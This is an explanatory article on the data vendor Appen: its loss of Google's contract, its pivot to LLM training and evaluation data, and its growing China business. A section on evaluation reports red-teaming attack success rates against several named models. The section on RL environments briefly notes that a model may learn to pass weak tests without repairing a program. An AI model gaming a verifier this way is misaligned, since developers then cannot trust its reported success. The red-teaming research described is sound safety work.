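# Appen's turn to training and evaluation data for large language models after 2024

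## How Appen lost Google and what it tried next

Appen is an Australian company that supplies human-made data for training and testing artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It was founded in 1996, is based in Sydney and trades on the Australian Securities Exchange (ASX). Most of the work is done remotely by freelance contractors, whom Appen calls its crowd and who number more than one million by its own count. For years its main customers were technology firms that wanted to improve their search engines, voice assistants and advertising systems. In January 2024 Google, the source of almost a third of Appen's revenue, ended its contract. Appen has since rebuilt itself around data for large language models (LLMs), the AI models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The company reports in US dollars, and its financial years are calendar years.

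### What Appen sold, and to whom

Appen's main work was annotation, which means adding labels, ratings or corrections to data used to train or test models. To judge search relevance, for example, a contractor tries a query and rates how accurate and relevant the results are. The search company then uses many such ratings to help improve its results. Kim Stagg, an Appen vice president, told CNBC (2023) that much of the work was answering questions like "Is this a good search or not".

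Other contractors gathered data instead of judging it. They helped voice assistants handle different accents, used a phone app to record breaking glass or background noise in cars, and mapped charging stations for electric vehicles. In Appen's *2022 Annual Report* (2023), management named three sources of growth for its part of the market: search and advertising relevance, voice interfaces, and computer vision, including for self-driving cars.

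Few companies run search engines or voice assistants in dozens of languages, and those that do need a steady supply of human judgments. Appen (2024) explained in its interim report for the first half of that year that the big US technology companies provided their own annotation software and Appen provided the people, so the customers didn't have to employ a large and diverse workforce themselves. Microsoft, Apple, Meta, Google and Amazon accounted for 80% of Appen's revenue, according to CNBC. Appen's own figure for its five largest customers was 77.1% in the first half of 2023. These relationships had lasted more than nine years on average, but a customer that owned the software and hired only the labour could leave quickly.

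Appen's accounts at the time had two segments, Global Services and New Markets. Global Services covered work for large US technology companies on those companies' own platforms. New Markets covered everything else: work for the same customers on Appen's software (which Appen called Global Product), plus the enterprise, government and China units. Appen has since changed its segments. *FY25 results and FY26 outlook* (2026) lists Appen China, which also covers Japan and Korea, and Appen Global, which covers all other operations.

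Appen's revenue rose from around $60 million in 2015 to more than $440 million in 2021, then fell to $388.5 million in 2022 and $273.0 million in 2023. Profit fell faster. Appen prefers to report underlying EBITDA, which is profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, excluding items such as restructuring and transaction costs. It usually quotes this figure before currency effects, and auditors do not check it. By this measure, Appen made $78.8 million in 2021 and $13.6 million in 2022, then lost $20.4 million in 2023. Its statutory results, which include write-downs of earlier investments, were much worse, with losses of $239.1 million in 2022 and $118.1 million in 2023.

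By the end of 2023, management had some reason to think the worst was over. Appen had cut annual costs by $60 million and raised A$90 million from shareholders in two rounds, and in December it made a small underlying EBITDA profit of $3.2 million.

### The end of the Google contract

Google notified Appen on Saturday 20 January 2024 that it was terminating their global services contract. The following Monday, Appen told the stock exchange in its *Customer update and FY23 preliminary results* (2024) that the decision followed a "strategic review process" and that all projects would stop by 19 March. Appen said it had "no prior knowledge" of the decision.

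Google contributed $82.8 million to Appen's 2023 revenue, 30% of the year's total. The dollar figure appears in the filing of 22 January and again, three weeks later, in Appen's *Update on cost management* (2024). The journalist Jessica Sier mistakenly put the contribution at $86.8 million, and Vice's *Google Cuts Thousands of Workers Improving Search* mistakenly gave Google's share of revenue as 26%. In the filing, 26% is the gross margin on the Google work, which is the share of that revenue left after Appen had paid the crowd workers.

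Appen's margin after crowd costs was 36.3% across the whole company in 2023, according to its *FY24 results and FY25 outlook* (2025), so Google's projects were among the less profitable ones. They brought in about $21.5 million after crowd costs, some 22% of the company's total after those costs. Losing them was still a serious setback for a business that had just lost $20.4 million before currency effects.

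Explaining the decision, Google spokesperson Courtenay Mencini said the company was reviewing its suppliers to make its vendor operations "as efficient as possible", according to IBTimes UK's *Google Part Ways With Key Partner In Bard Development*. Mencini did not criticise Appen's work or mention automation, so Google's decision is weak evidence for any particular theory of what went wrong at Appen.

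Appen's shares fell by as much as 41% that Monday, to 27 Australian cents, Business News Australia (2024) reported. Investors in the November capital raising had paid 55 cents a share. The price had peaked at A$42.44 in August 2020.

The Alphabet Workers Union estimated in *Appen Contractors Speak Out Against Contract Cancellation* (2024) that at least 2,000 contractors in the United States and Canada stood to lose their work without severance pay. They worked for RaterLabs, an Appen subsidiary, rating results for Google Search and answers from Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. Google had earlier put its total pool of raters at 16,000, which would make the group about one in eight.

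Many of these raters had spent years campaigning over pay. Some had earned as little as $10 an hour. A raise in January 2023 took the rate to between $14 and $14.50, CNBC reported, still below the $15 that Google said in 2019 its contractors must pay. In June 2023 Appen faced charges from the US National Labor Relations Board over the alleged firing of six freelancers who had spoken publicly about working conditions. They later got their jobs back.

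### Why generative AI did not rescue Appen sooner

Appen's revenue was falling while technology companies invested heavily in generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. People who knew the business disagreed about why Appen had not benefited, despite its million contractors and long ties to the biggest developers.

Appen's *1H23 results and FY2023 outlook* (2023) attributed the poor half-year to "challenging external operating and macroeconomic conditions". The company's *2023 Annual Report* gave more specific reasons: one large customer had sharply reduced its spending on human annotation, many others had slowed investment in their existing models while they worked out what to do about generative AI, and the technology industry as a whole was cutting costs.

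Former employees, most of them speaking anonymously, told CNBC that the company was to blame and described years of weak quality control. One former department manager said that some annotators ran automated tools over data that clients believed people were labelling by hand. Clients who did not get the clean data they expected left for competitors such as Labelbox and Scale AI. The manager said the enterprise unit went from more than 250 clients to fewer than 100 in 18 months.

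The former staff also complained that one team served about five giant customers, another served everyone else, and the two barely communicated. Appen replied that it had since merged the two teams and had won 89 new clients in the first half of 2023.

Tobias Yao, a portfolio manager at Wilson Asset Management, which held no Appen shares, was more pessimistic, telling Sier that the human input Appen relied on "isn't really needed now".

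In the first half of 2023, Appen's revenue fell by about $44 million from a year earlier, with about $38 million of the decline in Global Services, the segment that served its largest customers. Departing enterprise clients therefore cannot explain most of the decline, even if the data they received was bad. This supports management's version, at least on where the revenue was lost. But a general slowdown does not explain why, as CNBC reported, companies were spending less with Appen and much more with rivals that already specialised in generative AI. Poor data quality and a divided sales effort are plausible reasons for that part of the loss, though the evidence comes from a handful of former insiders.

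Yao's claim was too broad. Excluding Google, generative AI projects grew from 1.6% of Appen's revenue in the first half of 2023 to 14.7% a year later, and people did much of that work. Yao was more accurate about the older tasks. As recently as the first half of 2026, Appen Global's revenue fell 27% from a year earlier, which Appen attributed in its *H1 FY26 results* (2026) to lower volumes of traditional work that newer projects had not yet replaced.

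Demand had shifted to workers with specialist knowledge or writing skill. Erik Vogt, Appen's vice president of solutions, told CNBC in 2023 that recent projects had called for doctors, lawyers and people who knew a particular project-tracking program. Stagg said there was a need for good creative writers and for experts in sport, hobbies and medicine. Appen had built its crowd to rate search results, which gave it no obvious head start in finding such people. Lisa Braden-Harder, its chief executive until 2015, doubted that the company's experience in labelling data was still an advantage.

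### A new chief executive and a smaller company

Armughan Ahmad, who had started as Appen's CEO in January 2023, stepped down on 5 February 2024, two weeks after the Google announcement, and Ryan Kolln replaced him the same day. Appen's *Ryan Kolln appointed CEO and Managing Director* (2024) presents Kolln as an internal candidate who had joined in 2018 after working as a network engineer and strategy consultant. He led the purchase of the annotation-software firm Figure Eight, helped set up the China and US government divisions, and became chief operating officer in 2023.

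A week later, Appen said it would cut $13.5 million of annual costs, most of it tied directly to the Google projects, and would eventually close its offices in Toronto and in Bellevue, near Seattle. In the same notice, management acknowledged that reaching profitability in 2024 on its cash measure would depend largely on growth from customers outside the big technology companies, and that the timing of this growth was uncertain. Appen completed the cuts by the end of June.

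Kolln's plan, which Appen published with its annual results at the end of February, divided the market into three groups of customers. For traditional customers, Appen would automate more of the work. It would supply LLM developers with training data and human feedback; it already had 22 such customers at the end of 2023. It would sell ordinary businesses software for adapting an existing language model to their needs. The software was a version of the annotation platform Appen had acquired with Figure Eight, and a company's data scientists would use it to collect examples and corrections from in-house experts. Appen also set out to replace its ageing crowd-management system and rebuild its sales team.

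While the plan was taking shape, Innodata, a competing US data firm, made a confidential, non-binding proposal on 13 February to buy Appen (Innodata, 2024). *Australia's Appen slumps as Innodata withdraws buyout bid over confidentiality breach*, by Ojha and Jain for Reuters, reported that Innodata offered A$0.70 of its stock for each Appen share, more than double the market price at the time. The ASX queried Appen about unusual trading on 12 March, and Appen disclosed the proposal in its reply. Innodata withdrew within two days, saying the proposal was meant to stay confidential, as Appen (2024) confirmed to the exchange. Telus International had also made and then revoked an offer for Appen in 2022.

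Appen's plan fell short with the customers who were supposed to make it less dependent on a few giants. In the first half of 2024 the enterprise unit signed 21 new clients, and its average deal grew to $185,000 from $106,000 a year earlier. At that average, 21 deals are worth less than $4 million, compared with the $82.8 million that Google had paid in 2023. Existing large projects were also shrinking. Full-year revenue from the enterprise and government divisions combined fell 30.2% to $26.0 million, and Kolln told shareholders in February 2025 that "we are yet to see material traction".

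Six months later, Appen's *H1 FY25 results and FY25 outlook & guidance* (2025) announced that the company would scale back investment in its US government division from the second half of 2025, saving about $4 million a year. Management blamed uncertainty over US policy for the division's lack of meaningful short-term revenue. Appen's growth in 2024 had come from generative AI projects, some for customers in China and some for the same large technology companies it had been trying to rely on less.

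## What Appen sells to developers of language models

After losing Google's business, Appen turned to generative AI projects that cover much of the work people do on an LLM once it has learned from large amounts of text. Contractors write example answers, compare answers from the model, grade its performance and look for ways to make it misbehave. Appen also builds simulated tasks in which models learn by trial and error. According to Appen's *30 years at the intersection of human intelligence and AI*, 80% of the world's leading LLM builders are customers. Appen does not say which builders it counts as leading, or how much they buy.

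### Example answers and comparisons

An LLM that has only learned to continue text often follows instructions badly. Developers improve it with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model further to reproduce good answers to example prompts. This makes it more likely to respond in a similar way to new questions. Appen's contractors write the prompts and answers, or rewrite a model's flawed answers.

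Writing good answers takes time, so developers also collect preference data, for which a person compares two or more model answers and records which is better. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that nobody can capture everything people value in a single formula, but people can much more easily tell a good answer from a bad one.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these comparisons in two stages. The developer first trains a second model, called a reward model, to score answers by predicting which ones people will prefer. The LLM then writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. People don't have to read most of those answers, so mistakes in the original comparisons can affect a lot of later training.

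Appen did both kinds of work for Cohere, which develops LLMs for businesses. According to Appen's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), contractors ranked pairs of answers, scored replies in longer conversations, wrote complex prompts and rewrote answers for SFT. They logged more than 2,400 expert hours in 12 weeks. Cohere used the results in several rounds of training, but Appen doesn't report how much the model improved.

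That is about 200 hours a week, or five people working full time. Nearmap, an aerial-imagery company whose pictures Appen labels, has committed to at least 180,000 hours a year. If the Cohere project is typical, Appen has to earn far more per hour from expert feedback than from its older work to replace that work's revenue.

### Why rater quality matters

A common way to train a reward model is to use the Bradley–Terry model, which converts the scores of two answers into the chance that a person will prefer one of them. If answer A has score *a* and answer B has score *b*, then:

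P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Suppose someone asks a bank's chatbot how to cancel a transfer. Answer A gives all the steps and scores 1.2, while answer B leaves one out and scores 0.2. The gap is 1.0, so the formula gives A a 73% chance of being preferred.

If careless raters flip 10% of the labels at random, A keeps 658 of its 731 wins and gains 27 from B, for a total of 685. The developer, who sees only these labels, would use the formula to estimate a score gap of ln(0.685 / 0.315), or about 0.78 instead of 1.0. Collecting more labels of the same quality would make the estimate more precise, but it would not correct the error of 0.22.

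Flipped labels do more damage when one answer is clearly better. With 10% of labels flipped, a perfect answer can win no more than 90% of its comparisons, and a true gap of 3.0 shrinks to about 1.8. The reward model then has trouble telling a slightly better answer from a far better one.

Unlike random errors, errors that many raters share can put the worse answer ahead. Appen's *Subject Matter Expert RLHF* warns that ordinary crowd workers cannot judge whether a diagnosis is sound or a legal argument is correct, and that it takes expertise to tell a better answer from a more confident one. If 60% of raters chose a confident but wrong answer, the reward model would score it about 0.4 higher than the correct one, and training would push the LLM towards the mistake. For this kind of work, Appen recruits people with medical, legal or scientific qualifications, tests them in their subject, and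 asks them to explain each choice, which also helps the developer refine its grading criteria.

### From a general crowd to specialists

Contractors find projects, take qualifying tests and manage their payments through a website called CrowdGen. Appen's staff design projects and manage the workforce in a separate system, Mercury. Contractors annotate the data on the AI Data Platform (ADAP), which customers can also use with their own employees. For Cohere, Appen connected a custom version of ADAP directly to the customer's model, so that human feedback could reach training almost immediately. Appen's business in China has its own platforms.

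Appen now markets this workforce mainly on its expertise. CrowdGen's *Where expert contributors shape frontier AI* tells contractors that "expert judgment is the product", and Appen's *Human data for frontier AI* promises developers clinicians, attorneys and quantitative researchers "rather than generalist annotators". Competitors have made the same shift. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, a speaker from Mercor, which recruits experts, describes a "giant transition" away from low-skilled crowd work heading into 2024. Mercor profits from that view, but the view fits the kinds of projects Appen has been winning.

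Appen still needs its large crowd. According to its annual report, consumer products generally require many contractors across the countries where the products will be used, while business products require smaller groups of selected experts. It is hard to tell from Appen's marketing how many experts it can draw on. Appen cites more than 100 specialist fields in its annual report but 50 on its RLHF page.

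Customers seem happier with Appen's results than they were. In Appen's surveys, its net promoter score, the percentage of customers very likely to recommend the company minus the percentage unlikely to, rose from 57 in 2024 to 68 in 2025. Appen attributes the rise to smoother operations and better project results. This is encouraging after former employees complained about data quality in 2023, but the score measures the satisfaction of current customers, which is only indirect evidence that the data is accurate.

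The crowd's score fell over the same period, from 33 to 22. Appen blames a shortage of projects and unstable earnings at certain times of the year, and admits it could allocate people better when a customer needs a lot of data quickly. The two scores may be connected, since customers praised Appen's ability to adapt to sudden changes while contractors bore the uneven workload. Specialists with other income can easily leave, so the lower score is a risk to quality as well as a problem for the workers.

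### Evaluation and red-teaming

In model evaluation, people grade a model's answers against fixed criteria, and the developer uses the grades to compare versions and decide what to improve. Red-teaming means trying to make a model behave badly so that its developer can find and fix weaknesses. Appen has published several studies that show how this work is done.

For *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026), 26 red-teamers wrote 726 prompts that sought help with illegal activity, disinformation or unethical behaviour. Half were text only and half included an image. The researchers gave the same prompts to four models and later to a newer model from each developer. Raters who did not know which model had written an answer scored its harmfulness from 1 to 5, producing 82,256 ratings in all. The table shows how often an attack succeeded.

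| Developer | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 19% | GPT-5: 27% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 3.5: 9% | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 19% |
| Mistral | Pixtral 12B: 62% | Pixtral Large: 55% |
| Alibaba | Qwen VL Plus: 39% | Qwen Omni: 34% |

The newer OpenAI and Anthropic models refused far fewer requests outright than their predecessors, which may help explain why more attacks succeeded. The panel of raters also shrank from 17 people to 12, which could account for some of the change. Stricter raters alone would not explain why two developers' results got worse while the other two improved. The paper gives inconsistent rates for the older models. For example, its main text puts Claude Sonnet 3.5 below 3%. Only the rates in the table match the changes Ford and colleagues report between generations.

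A second study, *Be My Cheese?* (Van Doren, Ford and colleagues, 2026), tested seven models on translating marketing emails into 15 languages. Five native speakers of each language rated the translations from 0 to 3. Whole emails averaged 1.68. GPT-5 scored highest (2.10) and Cohere's small Aya Expanse 8B lowest (1.09). Models handled references to holidays fairly well (2.20) but struggled with idioms (1.65) and puns (1.45). Several turned "will you brie mine?" into "be my cheese", which is grammatical but loses the joke.

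The raters agreed only moderately, at 0.45 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement on puns was 0.31. Skilled raters can have different tastes, so recruiting better raters will not remove all disagreement from preference data.

In May 2026 Appen also contributed to the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public speech-recognition benchmark run by Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) explains that developers can raise their scores by training on the public test recordings, or on similar ones, without making their models better in real use. Hugging Face therefore added private recordings from Appen and another vendor, DataoceanAI. Appen supplied seven sets, about ten hours in total, of scripted and spontaneous English in Australian, Canadian, Indian and American accents.

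The main measure is the word error rate, which compares a model's mistakes with the number of words spoken. On the public recordings, an IBM model led with an average of 5.33%. When the private recordings were included, Zoom's Scribe v1 took first place with 6.24%. Appen (2026) describes this as a climb from fourth place, but Zoom's model is missing from the public top five that Appen prints in the same post. Appen also credits the change to its own recordings, although the private recordings include DataoceanAI's too.

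Both vendors sell speech data to the companies whose models the leaderboard ranks. Hugging Face asked them not to give customers the test recordings, but acknowledges that training on similar data from the same vendor could still raise a model's score. It leaves the private results out of the default ranking and publishes only combined scores, which makes it harder to target one vendor's data.

Appen's latest benchmark covers computer security. *In Security, a Missed Bug Beats a False Alarm Every Time* (Sinanan-Singh, 2026) reports tests of 21 models on 141 human-verified software vulnerabilities. Even the best model missed nearly four in ten. The benchmark ranks models by recall, the share of real vulnerabilities they find. A model could achieve perfect recall by flagging everything, so a buyer would also need to know the false-alarm rate.

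Appen has a commercial interest in showing that models still need human help. The translation study is the easiest to check, because Appen has released the materials needed to repeat it.

### Reinforcement learning environments

A reinforcement learning environment is a simulated task with a way of scoring results. According to Appen's *Agentic Task and Verifier Design*, experts first specify the goal, the tools the model may use, the starting conditions, and what counts as success or failure. Appen then builds a sandbox, where the model can act without affecting anything outside it, and a verifier, which scores the result without a person reviewing every step.

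In a coding task, for example, the model might receive a broken program and tools for editing and running it. The verifier checks whether the repaired program passes a set of tests. The developer has the model attempt the task many times and uses the scores to make successful approaches more likely. Before this training begins, Appen can supply recordings of experts completing similar tasks for the model to imitate.

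A badly designed verifier can reward the same wrong behaviour on every attempt, whereas a careless rater spoils individual labels. If the tests in the coding example are too easy, the model may learn to pass them without repairing the program. Appen therefore lists among its requirements for this work that a model cannot exploit the rewards.

Epoch AI, a research group, found that developers use environments mainly for reinforcement learning. An employee of a start-up that builds environments estimated that requests for this use outnumbered requests for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to one. Developers also use a model's successful attempts as examples for further training.

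### Projects that began in 2026

At Appen's *2026 Annual General Meeting* (2026) in May, Kolln described five projects from that year:

- **Robotics:** Contractors labelled actions in first-person videos of people at work and graded robots that people were operating remotely. They had delivered more than 50,000 units of data.
- **Code review:** Experts looked for vulnerabilities and other errors in the output of a leading coding model. The customer expanded the project several times after signing in the first quarter.
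- **Reinforcement learning environments:** Appen created tasks in 20 domains and delivered 1,000 artifacts, including documents that a model had generated and experts had corrected.
- **Music:** People in several countries compared music from different models.
- **Speech:** Appen supplied data in about 60 languages for a multilingual model, and the customer extended the work into a second phase.

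In these projects, developers hired Appen for work well beyond search ratings, and the repeat orders suggest that some of them were satisfied with the work. The numbers are a poor guide to the size of the business, because a "unit" could be a short label or a long evaluation and Appen gave no contract values. The speech and music projects also rely on Appen's long-standing ability to find people in many countries.

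### Do new capabilities require human data?

Kolln told the same meeting that human-generated data is "the only data type that can push a model into new capabilities". He argued that the leading developers have largely exhausted public text. He said that synthetic data, which other models generate, can make a model perform poorly in unfamiliar situations and can cause model collapse, a decline in quality over successive generations of models.

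Research from 2025 contradicts the word "only". In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek described training a model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. Its score on a US mathematics competition rose from about 16% to more than 70%. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues also did without human-written problems. Their model generated its own coding tasks, a computer checked the answers by running the code, and the model improved at both coding and mathematics.

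Checking also reduces the risk of model collapse, which is greatest when developers train each new model on unfiltered output from the last. A verifier can discard the failures, which is why the successful attempts that Epoch AI describes can make useful training data. AI feedback, where a model chooses the better of two answers, is another substitute for human labels. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, it is easier for models, as it is for people, to tell good answers from bad than to write good ones. But an AI judge can have consistent biases, which do the same damage as the shared errors of human raters.

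Appen's business does not fit Kolln's claim very well. In a white paper on reinforcement learning, Appen says that "the bottleneck in AI progress is no longer data" and that the difficulty is now in building realistic environments, which it sells. The 1,000 artifacts that Kolln presented as a success were synthetic, and experts corrected the errors.

A narrower version of the claim is easier to defend. Both 2025 experiments began with models that had already learned from large amounts of human writing. R1-Zero's answers were often hard to read and mixed languages, and DeepSeek fixed this in the final R1 partly by fine-tuning on thousands of examples that people had helped to edit. Automatic checks also work best where a computer can recognise a correct answer. No test can determine whether a pun works in Swahili or which of two songs people in Brazil will prefer, and the quality of a medical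 verifier depends on the experts who set its criteria.

Developers still need human work, but they may need fewer hours of it for each improvement. Comparing two answers produces one label, while a well-designed training environment gives the model a task it can attempt thousands of times. Appen can gain from this change if it charges enough for the design work, but a business that depended on selling ever more hours of routine annotation would not.

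## The business serving Chinese model developers

Appen's fastest-growing business since it lost Google as a customer has been Appen China, which sells data to Chinese technology companies and model developers. The segment brought in 25% of Appen's revenue in 2024 and 64% in the first half of 2026. It also covers Japan and Korea, but they appear to add very little. In its interim accounts for that half, Appen reported $76.2 million in revenue from contracts held by its Chinese entities, the same as the whole segment's revenue.

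### From self-driving cars to language models

In Appen's 2025 annual report, Kolln wrote that the Appen China team had moved from more traditional annotation, such as labelling data for self-driving cars, to generative AI. Demand grew strongly for specialist knowledge and for multimodal data, which combines text with images, audio or video.

In May 2026, Appen showed shareholders a list of services from across the whole company, which gives an idea of the range. For multimodal models, people label videos and score how attractive generated images look. Others test agents that operate software through its buttons and menus. Appen also sells prebuilt datasets, including recordings of dialects, data in less common languages and examples of image editing. It can sell the same dataset to several customers, but has to do custom work afresh each time.

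In July 2026, Appen (澳鹏 in Chinese) promoted a series of "hard example" datasets named Elite-DE at the World AI Conference in Shanghai (澳鹏, 2026). Hard examples are cases that models tend to get wrong, which makes them useful for both testing and further training.

Another source of growth is Chinese companies' expansion abroad. For a chatbot designed for users in China to succeed in Indonesia or Brazil, its developer needs a translated interface and local people to write realistic requests, judge whether the answers sound natural, and notice when something is offensive or wrong for that country. Appen has done this kind of work for US companies for years, and its worldwide crowd of workers should give it an advantage over vendors that recruit mainly in China.

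Appen doesn't disclose how much of the segment's revenue comes from this international work. It assigns revenue to the country of the Appen entity that holds the contract, so if people in Brazil rated answers for a Chinese company under a contract with Appen's Chinese entity, the revenue would count as Chinese. Much of the data behind "China revenue" could therefore be in languages other than Chinese.

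### Platforms and workers

Appen China uses its own software instead of the CrowdGen, Mercury and ADAP systems that the rest of the company uses. Its main platform, MatrixGo, handles data collection and annotation. Algorithms suggest labels, which annotators can then correct. MatrixGo also manages crowd workers and outside suppliers, which suggests that Appen China subcontracts some of its projects.

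In 2025 Appen China launched Elite AI, a platform for recruiting experts to work on LLMs. An AI system interviews applicants, and staff track each expert's skills with tags. The platform also publishes tasks and runs referral campaigns.

Three more tools followed the same year. MediGo is for annotating medical images and data for medical LLMs. RoboGo is for data used to train robots to act in the physical world. GUI Tracker collects training data for agents that use graphical interfaces. These agents need examples of people completing tasks on a screen, and ordinary web text rarely describes these tasks in enough detail.

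Appen China probably also relies more on employees than the rest of the company. Appen's spending on employed project workers rose 66% to $21.6 million in the first half of 2026, while payments for crowd services rose only 6% to $54.3 million. In its first-quarter report, Appen (2026) linked the increase to growth in projects that require employed workers. Appen Global was shrinking, so much of this growth was probably in China, where Appen had expanded its offices in late 2025. Employees are easier to supervise than remote contractors, which helps with quality and confidentiality, but they are harder to let go when a project ends.

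### Revenue and profit

Appen China's revenue grew 75% from $58.9 million in 2024 to $102.9 million in 2025. It reached $76.2 million in the first half of 2026, up 80% from a year earlier. Management attributes the growth to generative AI projects from new and existing customers.

The table shows each quarter in millions of dollars. The figures for the second quarter of 2026 are the half-year totals minus the first-quarter figures.

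| Quarter | Revenue | Underlying EBITDA |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 15.8 | 0.9 |
| Q4 2024 | 17.7 | 0.5 |
| Q1 2025 | 18.6 | 0.8 |
| Q2 2025 | 23.7 | 2.1 |
| Q3 2025 | 28.6 | 3.3 |
| Q4 2025 | 32.0 | 4.3 |
| Q1 2026 | 34.9 | 5.2 |
| Q2 2026 | 41.3 | 6.9 |

Quarterly growth slowed from 27% in the second quarter of 2025 to 9% in the first quarter of 2026, then rose to 18%. Quartr's *Appen Q3 2026 TU earnings summary* lists both China and Appen Global as contributors to the company's growth in the following quarter.

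Appen often describes the segment's size with an annualised run-rate, which is one month's revenue multiplied by 12. Appen China's run-rate was above $135 million in December 2025, $144 million in March 2026 and $175 million in June 2026. The June figure implies revenue of about $14.6 million that month. The segment's revenue for the whole second quarter of 2025 works out at about $95 million a year.

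A run-rate based on a single month can be a misleading guide to future revenue. If Appen sold a large prebuilt dataset in June, for example, multiplying by 12 would count that sale 12 times. So far, though, the run-rates have understated the next quarter's revenue. December's run-rate implied about $34 million a quarter, and Appen China made $34.9 million in the next one. March's implied $36 million, and the next quarter brought in $41.3 million.

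Profit has grown faster than revenue. Underlying EBITDA was $1.4 million in 2024, or 2.4% of revenue, and $10.6 million in 2025, or 10.3%. In the first half of 2026 it was $12.1 million, or 15.9%. Appen attributes the higher margin to more sales of prebuilt datasets, tight control of operating costs as revenue grew, and more generative AI projects, which pay better than the older work.

Appen China's revenue rose by $34.0 million and its underlying EBITDA by $9.2 million between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. It earned about 27 cents of underlying EBITDA for each additional dollar of revenue, compared with an average of 7 cents per dollar in the first half of 2025. Appen doesn't publish the segment's margin after project costs, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gain came from better-paid work and how much from spreading office and management costs over more sales.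 Savings from spreading those costs would reverse if revenue fell. Segment profit leaves out some head-office costs and share-based pay.

### Customers without names

Appen says it is the "vendor of choice" for top Chinese technology companies and model builders, and The Information's *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders* also describes it as increasingly serving Chinese developers. But Appen named no Chinese customers in its results announcements in 2026 or in Kolln's address to shareholders in May. The two customer case studies in its 2025 annual report are about Cohere and Nearmap, neither of which is Chinese. Such secrecy is common because developers rarely want competitors to know who supplies their training data, but it prevents outsiders from checking how many of China's leading developers use Appen or how long they have been customers.

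Appen's accounts show that it depends heavily on a few customers. In the first half of 2026, its five largest customers provided 67.9% of company revenue, or about $81.4 million. Appen Global's revenue was only $43.7 million. Even if all of that came from the top five, they would have spent another $37.7 million with Appen China, about half of that segment's revenue. The true share could be much higher.

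The same calculation for the first half of 2025 gives a minimum of 31%. Both figures are lower limits, so they don't prove that Appen China has become more dependent on its largest customers. They do show that the Chinese business depends on its largest customers, the same weakness that made the loss of Google so damaging.

### Is Appen the largest AI data company in China?

In the 2025 annual report, Kolln called Appen "the largest AI data company in China" and said its run-rate revenue was more than double that of its nearest competitor. At the May 2026 meeting, Kolln made the narrower claim that Appen China's revenue was "significantly larger" than that of the leading Chinese listed competitor, which the presentation identifies as DataOcean (listed in Shanghai as 688787). DataOcean and Appen both supplied private recordings for Hugging Face's speech leaderboard.

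Appen quotes no figures from DataOcean's accounts. If Kolln meant DataOcean by the nearest competitor, and used December's run-rate of about $135 million, DataOcean's run-rate would have to be below about $68 million for Appen's claim to hold. Checking the claim would require DataOcean's reported revenue. The figures should also cover the same period for both companies, because a single strong month can overstate the size of a business growing as quickly as Appen China.

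Even a confirmed lead over DataOcean would not prove that Appen is the largest AI data company in China. Private companies don't have to publish accounts as listed ones do, and large technology groups may have their own annotation teams. The claim to be the largest is Appen's own assessment. The claim that it leads DataOcean is more credible because it names a competitor that anyone can look up.

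### Working for both sides

Announcing the half-year results in August 2026, Kolln said Appen was one of the few data companies "working across both frontiers of AI", meaning Western and Chinese developers. Serving both makes good commercial sense. The Information reports that developers have cut their spending on data labelling from time to time, which has pushed vendors to look for customers in new countries. Between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, Appen Global's revenue fell by $16.1 million while Appen China's rose by $34.0 million, so Appen would have shrunk without its Chinese business.

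Demand in China also has government support. Stan (2026) reports in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* that Chinese accounts for only 1.3% of web content worldwide and that the government plans to build national AI datasets by 2028. In *The world faces an AI data crunch*, Jiang (2026) connects the effort to AI Plus, a national strategy to bring AI into industries across the economy. The plans could create more work for companies like Appen, but they could also favour Chinese-owned suppliers or produce datasets that compete with Appen's. Neither article mentions a restriction on foreign suppliers in its account of the policy.

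The most immediate risk in serving rivals is that confidential information will leak between them. A data vendor learns which skills a developer wants to improve from the prompts it has to write, how the model should behave from the grading instructions, and where the model is weak from red-teaming. Someone who moved between projects could pass on useful knowledge without copying any files. A US developer might therefore object to Appen's work for Chinese competitors, and a Chinese developer might object to its work for US ones.

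Appen China's separate platforms should make it easier to keep customers' data apart, and the business has obtained ISO 27701, an international certification for managing personal information. Appen reported no material data breaches in 2025. It also divides its core technology by region and limits access by employees' location and role, but it presents this as protection for its own intellectual property. The risk tables in the annual report don't explain whether or how Appen separates teams that work for competing developers.

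Appen also discusses politics only in general terms. It lists "geoeconomic confrontations" as an emerging risk and says it plans for political and economic uncertainty in important markets. It doesn't discuss what would happen if the US or Chinese government restricted its work, or if a customer made it choose between the two countries. Appen rated its overall strategic risk, which includes geopolitics, as unchanged in 2025, although China's share of revenue rose from 25% to 45% that year. It raised its rating for the risk of changing customer needs, but attributed the increase to demand for specialised services and stronger competition.

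The tables also refer to privacy and security regulation in several jurisdictions without naming the laws that govern particular projects. The legal risk probably varies with the data. Voice recordings and medical images can identify the people they came from, so sending them across borders is more sensitive than sending original mathematics problems, which contain little or no personal information. This is true whichever country the customer is in.

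None of Appen's 2026 results announcements reports a government restriction on its work for Chinese developers or the loss of a US customer because of that work. Nor is there evidence that its Chinese business contributed to its 2025 retreat from US government work. The idea that Appen might have to choose between the two countries remains speculation, but the choice would be expensive. Appen China made all of the company's segment profit in the first half of 2026, while Appen Global lost $4.5 million, and Kolln still wants to win more work from the leading US developers.

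## How far revenue and profit have recovered

Appen's revenue fell by 1.5% in 2025, but rose by 4.5% if revenue from Google is excluded from the 2024 total. Appen still earned some revenue from Google in early 2024, before the contract ended, and none in 2025. The 4.5% figure is therefore the better measure of how spending by Appen's other customers changed.

### Revenue with and without Google

The table shows both versions in millions of dollars. The totals for 2024 and 2025 come from Appen.

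| Year | All revenue | From Google | Excluding Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 273.0 | 82.8 | 190.2 |
| 2024 | 234.3 | 13.4 | 220.9 |
| 2025 | 230.8 | 0 | 230.8 |

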